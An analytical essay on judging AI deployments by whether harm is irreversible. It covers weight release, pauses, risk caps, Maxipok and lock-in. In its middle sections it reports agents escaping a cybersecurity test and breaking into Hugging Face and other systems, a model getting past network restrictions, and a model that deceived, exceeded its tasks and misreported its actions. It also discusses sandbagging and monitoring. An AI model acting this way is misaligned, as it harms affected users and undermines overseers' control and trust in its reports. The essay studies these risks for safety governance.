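A company that upgrades a chatbot on its own servers can usually restore the old version quickly. Someone who followed the new version's bad medical advice in the meantime may never recover, which is a good reason to test the upgrade, but humanity's future isn't at stake. Some upgrades, though, are bigger changes than the word suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before release if a model can give people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. Assessors should therefore look at what the new version can do that the old one couldn't.

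When an AI has write access, whether its errors count as irreversible depends on whether the system being judged is the patient or the hospital. A patient who dies from a wrong dose is in an absorbing state, but the hospital continues to operate. The hospital can protect its patients with backups, a log of every change and a rule that a doctor must approve new doses. Someone must also decide who can turn these protections off. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle in its guide to model behavior, so users can explicitly override it. This may make no practical difference, since users already had similar powers. But in a hospital, the user who can override the principle is a member of staff, while the patient bears the loss.

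Nobody can recall released weights once other people have copied them. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, fix it or withdraw it, but loses all of these powers over released copies. The futures in which the weights are public therefore form a closed set, as do the years from 1902 onwards. Both sets contain plenty of good futures, so release is not itself ruin.

Releasing a model's weights may raise the hazard for a long time. Suppose a model adds a one in a million chance of human extinction in each year that people can use it. If its developer hosts it and withdraws it after a year, the added risk is one in a million. If the developer releases the weights and the hazard stays the same for a century, the total is about 1 in 10,000. If defences improve so quickly that the hazard halves every year, the total never exceeds two in a million. The decision therefore depends heavily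 on whether defenders can catch up. They can often fix software within days of discovering a flaw, but a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to develop and distribute.

State functions vary just as much in how easily a handover to AI can be reversed. If software that sorts tax forms performs badly, a government can hire clerks again. Courts, elections, the police and the army are different because people would need them to reverse every other handover. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition is that people must keep effective decision rights and the means to replace the system. A government could test this by running the office without AI for a week each year. If the staff no longer know how to do the work, or the system's operator can refuse the trial, the handover is already becoming harder to reverse. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*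 (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said control could pass to AI by accident or by design. A week-long trial is more likely to catch an accidental transfer of control than a deliberate one.

Training needs scrutiny before it begins, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. A company can delete a dangerous model only while it controls every copy. OpenAI's framework also describes a more gradual danger, in which AI speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI fears that its staff might then be unable to spot new risks in time, including risks to human control. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until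 it has specified adequate safeguards.

### The objection that the line is too narrow

A critic could accept all five verdicts and still find the line nearly useless. If assessors treat a deployment as a risk of ruin only when they can name a path to ruin and show that it is probable, almost everything passes. For example, they can name a path from released weights to a deadly pandemic, but they can't show that any particular release will probably lead to one. The same is true of most training runs.

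If any chance of irreversible ruin above zero is enough to fail the test, no deployment decision can pass. Even a routine chatbot upgrade might mislead a general during a nuclear crisis, and so might the old chatbot if it were kept.

A limit somewhere in between, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per deployment, would make the verdict depend on a probability that nobody knows. Two careful assessors might put the chance of ruin from one training run at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million, and neither could prove the other wrong. The people in charge could then choose whichever figure suited them.

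### Why nobody can measure the deciding number

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the chance of ruin is below 1 in 10,000. If it were exactly 1 in 10,000, then *n* independent deployments would all end safely with probability 0.9999^*n*. For 95% confidence that the chance is lower, the regulator needs enough safe deployments to bring this probability down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

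At one deployment a week, this would take more than 570 years.

The trials also have to be independent and alike. Thirty thousand conversations with one model aren't independent, because they share any flaw that training left in it. If the trials are instead thirty thousand releases of steadily more capable models, they aren't alike, and safe experience with the weak models is little evidence that the strong ones are safe.

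Nobody can measure the hazard of extinction directly, because any record of AI deployments that people can read will contain no extinctions, however high the hazard was. Permanent disempowerment might leave people alive to record it, but they could no longer use what they learned.

Testers can establish a lower limit on the chance of ruin by dividing the path to it into steps. Suppose a model could cause ruin only by escaping from its test environment, evading shutdown and then taking lasting control. If fewer than 1 in 100 models escape, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those evade shutdown, the chance of both is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that a single chance is below 1 in 100 takes only about 300 safe trials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of the first step, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet or cross security boundaries.

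This works only if the figure for evading shutdown comes from models that have escaped. A model capable of escaping is probably also better than most at evading shutdown, so testers who measured the steps on different models would underestimate the total. A model might also behave differently under test. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and recommends tests that overcome it, or else a cautious estimate of what the model could do. Even then, nobody can safely test the last step, in which the model takes lasting control.

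Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopts this as a goal for training its most advanced models. OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case can still expose a weak assumption, but the final probability is estimated rather than measured.

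### Ordinary harms and series of decisions

One reply to the critic is that a deployment can pass the irreversibility test and still be refused. If a hospital's agent would probably kill a patient every month, the hospital should refuse to deploy it, and doesn't need a theory of ruin to reach that decision. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify forbidding a deployment, delaying it or requiring expensive safeguards.

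That covers wrong doses, fraud and most other everyday failures. It doesn't help with a deployment that carries a small, unmeasured chance of ruin, because leaving that chance out of the ordinary analysis makes the deployment look better than it is. It also leaves open how to treat harm that lasts for centuries and then ends.

Another reply is to apply the line to policies and series of deployments. Suppose ten developers each make 20 important deployments a year for ten years. To keep the total risk of ruin below 1%, they would have to keep the average risk per deployment below about 1 in 200,000. No single deployment need look alarming, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each would allow a total risk of about 18% across all 2,000.

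Reviewing a whole policy can also reveal a path to disempowerment that isn't visible in any single decision. Handing one tax office to AI doesn't disempower anyone, but a policy of automating every public job that AI can do more cheaply might eventually include the courts and the police. Each step would leave fewer people able to object to the next. A reviewer could approve the policy with an exception for the courts and the police, without having to estimate the risk from each office.

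The same approach shows a weakness in comparing each release only with what rivals have already done. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible for a single decision, but if several companies relax their standards in response to one another, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk while the total keeps rising.

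Reviewers still have to decide which decisions belong in a series. "All uses of AI" includes something dangerous and "this company's customer-service bots" probably doesn't, so people could choose the description that leads to the verdict they want. A fairer method is to group all the decisions that one rule would permit. For example, if a company justifies a release by saying that similar weights are already public, the reviewer should consider every release that this reason would allow. This prevents the company from treating a general permission as a single exception, though it doesn't supply the missing probability.

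### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. It later emerged that agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also found more than 50 instances in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing websites.

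For a user whose private photograph appeared online, the loss may be permanent, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. None of the incidents was ruin for humanity, because people could still investigate, stop training and rebuild the systems, and OpenAI did all three.

California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if the allegation is right, people lost control of some agents for a time, which is very different from humanity losing control of its future.

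The incidents are still relevant to ruin, because containment would probably have to fail on the way to an AI takeover. But we can learn little from them about how often such a failure would end in ruin. If all 80 incidents happened and were independent and alike, and none ended in ruin, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of ruin per incident was below about 3.7%. The true chance could be thousands of times lower.

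The July break-in also gives the critic some support. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. People who underestimate a model are unlikely to name the path by which it could cause a disaster, so a rule that required a named path before stopping a test would probably have let this one go ahead.

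OpenAI responded by requiring close monitoring during all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models at or above a stated level of capability. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, which is a lot, but it protects people even when nobody has predicted which run will go wrong.

The company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning in August and put its largest training run on hold. It was worried about the Hugging Face break-in and about evidence that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In the Preparedness Framework, the danger at that level is a "catastrophe" caused by attacks on military or industrial systems, or on OpenAI itself. An attack on nuclear command systems might lead to ruin, but most cyber catastrophes would leave people able to rebuild.

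OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. Its framework allows this because the Critical level requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. The rating measures what a model can do, not how likely it is to end civilization, so it isn't proof of ruin and doesn't by itself require opposing the release.

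On 20 September, a different research model bypassed the network restrictions on its training and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act.

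Contact with a chatbot was plainly not ruin, so that event alone would not have justified such a long pause. The case for pausing depends on treating the run as part of a series. OpenAI was training increasingly capable models, had found that more capable models were harder to monitor, and had seen its containment fail twice in about ten weeks. If containment keeps failing while models become more dangerous, the hazard rises from one run to the next. Applied to the whole series, the line favors pausing to repair the means of stopping a model. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether 11 days were enough.

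OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the reply about ordinary harms better. The company had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes acted beyond its authorized tasks and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She gave a product-safety reason and didn't claim that the release would threaten humanity.

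This was enough to justify holding the model back. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could do a lot of damage in a bank or hospital. OpenAI also kept the underlying base model for future versions, so fairly little was lost by waiting. The absorbing-state line alone would probably have allowed the release, but the ordinary analysis ruled it out. The two are meant to work together in this way, though the case also shows that the line can't replace a good safety standard.

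Developers can pause without a safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its six-week delay in the first stage of training new advanced models was unrelated to any safety incidents. Such a delay makes more sense as a policy for a series of models than as a judgment about a single model.

### How companies and lawmakers define irreversible harm

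OpenAI's framework comes close to the line in one respect and departs from it in others. The company closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can track the capability behind the harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
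4. **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

The framework covers many disasters that fall far short of ruin. Its last criterion contains an "or", so a cyberattack that kills 5,000 people in a day qualifies even if the country recovers completely. "Irremediable" also refers to the harm itself, so it can cover deaths in a society that still has a good future.

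OpenAI's five criteria are narrower than the line in other ways. Gradual disempowerment might be ruinous, but it may never produce a sudden disaster, and it has no obvious test, so it could fail the measurability criterion even if nobody could remedy it. OpenAI can study risks that don't meet all five criteria, but it doesn't give them the same fixed thresholds. It calls AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable" and accepts that new risks may need significant safeguards before anyone has seen the harm.

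OpenAI's framework partly avoids the critic's dilemma by requiring a path that someone can name, even if it is improbable. It also measures capabilities instead of the chance of ruin. These choices make the rules usable, but someone still has to judge how much a capability raises the risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these criteria may change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with European and Californian requirements, uses a much lower threshold. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the company's most advanced models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. A government has good reason to want a company to prepare for such an event, but the harm would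 be tiny compared with the loss of humanity's future.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models guides the choices they make while working. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they want Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Oversight is one of the most important exits from a bad state, because people who can still correct an AI system can recover from many of its mistakes.

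Unrecoverable situations are also a concern in the constitution. "Unrecoverable" is closer to the absorbing-state test than "irreversible" is, but an unrecoverable loss can be much smaller than a threat to humanity. If an agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, the family can't get them back, so a careful agent should ask first.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Taken literally, "irreversible" would cover very little, because engineers can eventually rebuild almost any power grid or water system. If it meant that the old equipment could not be restored, it would cover cases in which a better grid replaces the damaged one. A workable reading would need a deadline for restoring service, such as the point at which people would suffer serious harm. The Act also counts deaths and serious harm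 to health as serious incidents, even when no infrastructure is disrupted. The definition helps determine which incidents companies must report, so it makes sense for it to include events far smaller than ruin.

The statement closest to the line came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender "humanity's control over its own future", according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They don't say explicitly that the loss would have to be permanent, but control over the future is what permanent disempowerment would take away.

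Their proposal would let the limits rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. It also covers AI that does what its makers intend. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their concern that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. An assessor who checked only for hostile or disobedient AI would miss this risk.

To set the limits, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to judge risk, because two equally capable models could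 carry very different risks if people could switch off only one of them. OpenAI's proposed criteria for passing the first limit therefore focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model, which testers can at least check before they lose the ability to stop it.

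## Adding a second test for lasting but escapable harm

Someone who cares only about ruin still has good reason to prevent damage that people can repair. The fish stock in the three-state chain can die out only after it has been overfished, so anything that makes overfishing rarer or recovery faster postpones extinction.

### What damage costs in the three-state chain

Let *S* be the expected number of years until ruin for a sound stock, and *D* the expected number for a damaged one. Each year adds 1 to the count, and the stock then carries on from whichever state it has reached:

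*S* = 1 + 0.99*S* + 0.01*D*

*D* = 1 + 0.10*S* + 0.89*D*

The damaged stock's 0.01 chance of ruin adds nothing to the second equation because no years follow ruin. The first equation gives *S* = 100 + *D*. Substituting that into the second gives *D* = 11 + 0.99*D*, so *D* is 1,100 years and *S* is 1,200.

The same steps work for any probabilities. If *d* is the yearly chance of damage, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the hazard for a damaged stock, then:

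*S* = 1/*d* + 1/*h* + *r*/(*dh*)

| Change to the chain | *d* | *r* | *h* | Expected years until ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1,200 |
| Recovery rate doubled | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2,200 |
| Chance of damage halved | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2,300 |
| Hazard while damaged halved | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2,300 |
| All three improvements | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 8,400 |
| No recovery at all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 200 |

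Faster recovery therefore helps almost as much as a lower hazard. If recovery were impossible, "damaged" and "ruined" would together form a closed set, and the stock would last only 200 years on average.

Damaging a sound stock shortens its expected survival by 100 years, the difference between *S* and *D*. Killing it outright would shorten it by 1,200. By this measure, certain damage is as bad as a 1 in 12 chance of immediate extinction. Damage also raises the chance of extinction within a century from 7.4% to 15.2%. A reviewer who looked only one year ahead would see a hazard of 1% and miss most of that increase.

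The same loss matters more when ruin is closer. For the gambler who bets one unit at a time and wins 55% of his bets, losing one unit when he has 20 raises his chance of eventual ruin from 1.8% to 2.2%. The same loss raises it from 13% to 16% when he has 10 units, and from 67% to 82% when he has only two.

### Harm that builds up

The chain leaves out the possibility that damage makes further damage more likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that writers on the subject usually imagine a "decisive" event, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system. She also describes an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

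Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have got through. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

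This explains why a weakened society is in more danger, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses weren't permanent, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, not that people can't recover from it. A better reason for worry is that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected countries to send help. In terms of the chain, her argument supports a higher chance of damage and a lower recovery rate more than it supports a new absorbing state.

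Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. She does not say where the critical thresholds are, so these bodies might see conditions getting worse without knowing how much time is left.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a mechanism that could lower the recovery rate. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken them further. For example, a criminal gang that bribes the police and frightens witnesses becomes harder to prosecute, so it can bribe and frighten more people. The gradual loss of influence to AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe could follow the same pattern.

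A small change to the chain shows roughly how much a spiral matters. Suppose the chance of recovery starts at 10% a year but halves with every year that the damage lasts, while the hazard stays at 1% a year. A damaged stock's chance of recovering before it dies out then falls from 91% to about 19%, and more than half of that 19% comes from the first year. Even if every recovery is complete, a sound stock lasts about 220 years on average instead of 1,200.

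Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt use "critical threshold" for the point after which people can no longer contain a threat. This point usually comes well before people lose all power. For example, a cult member may become too isolated and dependent to leave while still having some money and a few friends outside. One disaster can also have several thresholds. A pandemic might become impossible to stop long before it destroys key institutions, and longer still before it threatens extinction.

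They also distinguish three abilities people need to respond: working out what is wrong, acting on it, and cooperating with others. A threat that weakens any of these tends to leave people exposed to other dangers, much as HIV leaves patients open to infections that a healthy body would fight off.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks take this form. Their examples are analogies, and some of the spirals they mention, such as burnout and depression, often end in recovery, sometimes with outside help that humanity as a whole could not get. But their practical advice doesn't depend on how common spirals are. If the ability to respond may be shrinking, people should contain a problem early, even when its present effects look mild.

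### The case against caring only about ruin

In both of these arguments, damage is a step towards ruin. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that some lasting effects matter enormously even if they never lead to ruin.

MacAskill and Assadi criticize Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. They test the rule on an imaginary case in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and the choice is whether to create a strong world government. The government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future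 times.

They split the effect of a choice on the expected value of the future into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it, with *b* for the present course and *x* for the alternative. If catastrophe counts as zero, the change is:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

If the future on the present course is worth 1, the world government gains 0.01 from the lower risk and loses 0.05 from the worse future, a net loss of 4%. Under Maxipok only the gain counts, so the world government is the recommended choice. A strict cap on the probability of ruin could lead to the same mistake. A cap of 0.5%, for example, would rule out the present course but allow the world government.

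The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving six centuries without one would be about 94%. The government would then be slightly better if nearly all the value of the future lies beyond those six centuries.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless and nothing anyone did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy and consider three reasons for believing it:

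1. Any reasonably good civilization might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. They answer that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments that might change his mind. People with more wealth than they could ever use might devote it to moral aims, but the aims could be mistaken ones, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

2. There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most surviving civilizations come close to it. But even if goodness has a limit, badness doesn't seem to. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures would still differ greatly from one another.

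3. The best use of resources might be so much better than all the others that only futures devoted to it count for much. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. On the other hand, our senses respond less and less to each increase in light or sound, and pleasure may work the same way.

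They also make two general objections. First, groups with different values might divide up the future's resources, including other star systems. If half went to people who used them well and half to people who wasted them, the result would be roughly half as good as the best possible future. Second, since nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, we should give some weight to views on which middling futures are likely.

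The argument from division seems stronger than the argument from uncertainty, because it holds even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. It is less persuasive if thousands of groups share the resources, since their good and bad choices might average out to much the same total whatever we do now. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that the argument from uncertainty fails if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true than when it is false.

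The objection to Maxipok doesn't refute the absorbing-state test, which still lets losses short of ruin count. But it does show a problem with leaving those losses to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which usually discounts the future. At 3% a year, a loss 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of the same loss today, so the analysis would treat a permanent 5% decline much like one lasting a few decades.

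### Why the effects might last

A sceptic could reply that history washes out nearly everything except extinction. MacAskill answers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers have lost control of the future mainly because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't foresee what would upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove all three limits. Besides the self-preserving institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, he expects several mechanisms to matter:

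- Rulers could live indefinitely, either through medicine or as software. Stalin could have filled the army and the police with copies of himself.
- People could choose the values of the beings they create, so a dictator would need no secret police because his subjects would have been designed to approve of him.
- People could fix their own beliefs, as when a zealot makes himself unable to doubt his religion.
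- Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, new technology would no longer unsettle those in power.
- If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, whoever settles it first could keep it forever.

A regime could acquire all of this gradually. It might hold power for 10 years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It depends on how quickly the chance of losing power falls. If that chance stayed at 10% in each period, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If it started at 10% and halved each period, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

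MacAskill points out that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can leave, but rulers may be able to change society and never want to. A test for absorbing states therefore has to cover both whether an exit exists and how likely people are to use it.

He also doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. If none did, he gives aliens roughly an even chance of settling our part of space. If such civilizations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. These are guesses about events nobody has observed. They weaken the argument that only extinction has lasting effects, but extinction would still be final for humans.

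MacAskill believes that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for that figure. The mechanisms also depend on AI that doesn't exist yet, so they are better evidence that lasting change is possible than that it is likely.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

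Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the essay on spirals, objected to how the summary *Against Maxipok* discusses whether the rule is false. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he says that Maxipok is a heuristic that will sometimes give the wrong answer, so people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might use. Bostrom himself called it a rule of thumb.

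Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the things that could become locked in and move us away from the best futures would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. He offers this as an intuition and accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilization and a useless one.

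He is right that one counterexample doesn't defeat a rule of thumb, and that critics should offer something people can use instead. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the future lasts a million years at today's value, 0.1% of it is 1,000 years' worth. A collapse that destroyed 5,000 years' worth would qualify even if recovery were certain. But the 0.1% is as hard to measure as a small probability of ruin, so a company deciding whether to release a model could hardly apply it.

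Still, the world government example shows that the heuristic goes wrong when a small cut in the risk of ruin comes with a large and lasting loss. A second test can check for such losses directly.

### A two-part test

The first part is a cap on the risk of ruin over the whole horizon. A cap on only the next year's risk would miss cases where damage leads to ruin later.

The second part applies to everything that passes the cap. It grades the worst plausible harm from 0 to 3 on four measures:

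| Grade | Recovery time | Recovery cost, including losses in the meantime | Who can carry out the recovery | Closeness to ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under a month | Trivial | Whoever caused the harm | No known path |
| 1 | Up to five years | Serious for some families or firms | Existing institutions, working as usual | Three or more further failures |
| 2 | Up to a century | Serious for a whole country | Many parties who would first have to cooperate | Two further failures |
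| 3 | Longer, or never | Serious for most of the world | Nobody we can count on | One further failure |

If the cost grade is 0, no special scrutiny is necessary. Without this rule, a lost wisdom tooth would get a 3 for recovery time, and the test would again treat every permanent loss as important. For other harms, the four grades add up to a score between 1 and 12. An organization might approve anything up to 4 itself, seek outside review from 5 to 8, and go ahead at 9 or above only if waiting would be worse. These cut-offs are illustrative, and the benefits still have to justify the harm at every level.

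The recovery-time scale measures only the harm itself. If the world is in an unusually dangerous period, even a short setback can also raise the risk of ruin. Cotton-Barratt suggests that losing only 10 years could mean living through much of that period again. If the risk of ruin is 20% a century, an extra 10 years of danger adds about 2.2%, which should be counted under the cap.

### Releasing model weights

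Suppose a company has a model that could help someone make a weapon capable of killing nearly everyone. In the earlier example, releasing the weights carried about a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction over a century, and hosting the model for a year carried a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. If the limit for a single decision is 1 in 100,000, hosting passes the first part of the test. Releasing the weights fails it, so that option doesn't need to be graded.

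A second model poses no such danger but is very good at breaking into computers. Nobody could recall its weights, but recovery only requires hospitals, banks and power companies to become secure again, which they can do while the copies still exist. The grades below are rough judgements about an imaginary model.

| Option | Time | Cost | Who | Closeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host it and monitor its use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
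| Release the weights now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Release them after defenders have used it for a year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Immediate release gets a 2 for recovery time because old equipment in hospitals and waterworks may stay in use for decades. It also gets a 2 for who can carry out the recovery, since thousands of organizations would have to fix their own systems and the developer could do little to help. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can at least cut off an attacker. A year's head start would let defenders repair the most important systems, but the release would still need outside review.

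The company should also score a policy of never releasing weights. If every developer adopted it, a few firms or governments might end up controlling all the strongest models. MacAskill and Assadi want to prevent that kind of concentration before it becomes permanent. An assessor might give the policy a 2 on every measure, for a total of 8. Although that is worse than the 7 for releasing this one model, the fair comparison is between policies, and a policy of releasing every similar model might well score higher than 7.

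### The price of grading

A yes-or-no line is easier to remember and enforce than a graded score. Even rival governments might agree not to risk human extinction, but they would struggle to agree on whether a harm should be graded 1 or 2. Four measures with four grades each give 256 possible results, and very different harms can have the same total.

The score's arithmetic is also crude. Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 on recovery time can mean going from five years to a hundred, while the same step on another scale may mean much less. The score adds the recovery rate and the hazard, but in the chain their effects multiply. Good estimates of the probabilities and losses are better than the score where they exist.

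Grading also gives people more ways to manipulate the result. A company that wanted to release the hacking model could make an optimistic but defensible argument for lowering three of the four grades by one each. The score would drop from 7 to 4, and the company could approve the release itself. It could also divide one harm into several and score them separately, or name an institution that could help in theory but has neither the staff nor the money.

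Some of this is preventable. Whoever sets the scales should do so before anyone knows which decisions the scales will apply to, and people who would profit from a decision shouldn't grade it. Claims about recovery should be demonstrated where possible. For example, a hospital that says it can restore its records in a day can try it on a copy. Assessors can also write down how long they expect full recovery from a harm to take, and raise the grades for similar decisions if it takes longer.

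The cap has to stay separate from the score. If a company could offset a risk of ruin with good grades for cost and recovery time, it would have a reason to argue for better grades until almost any risk looked acceptable.
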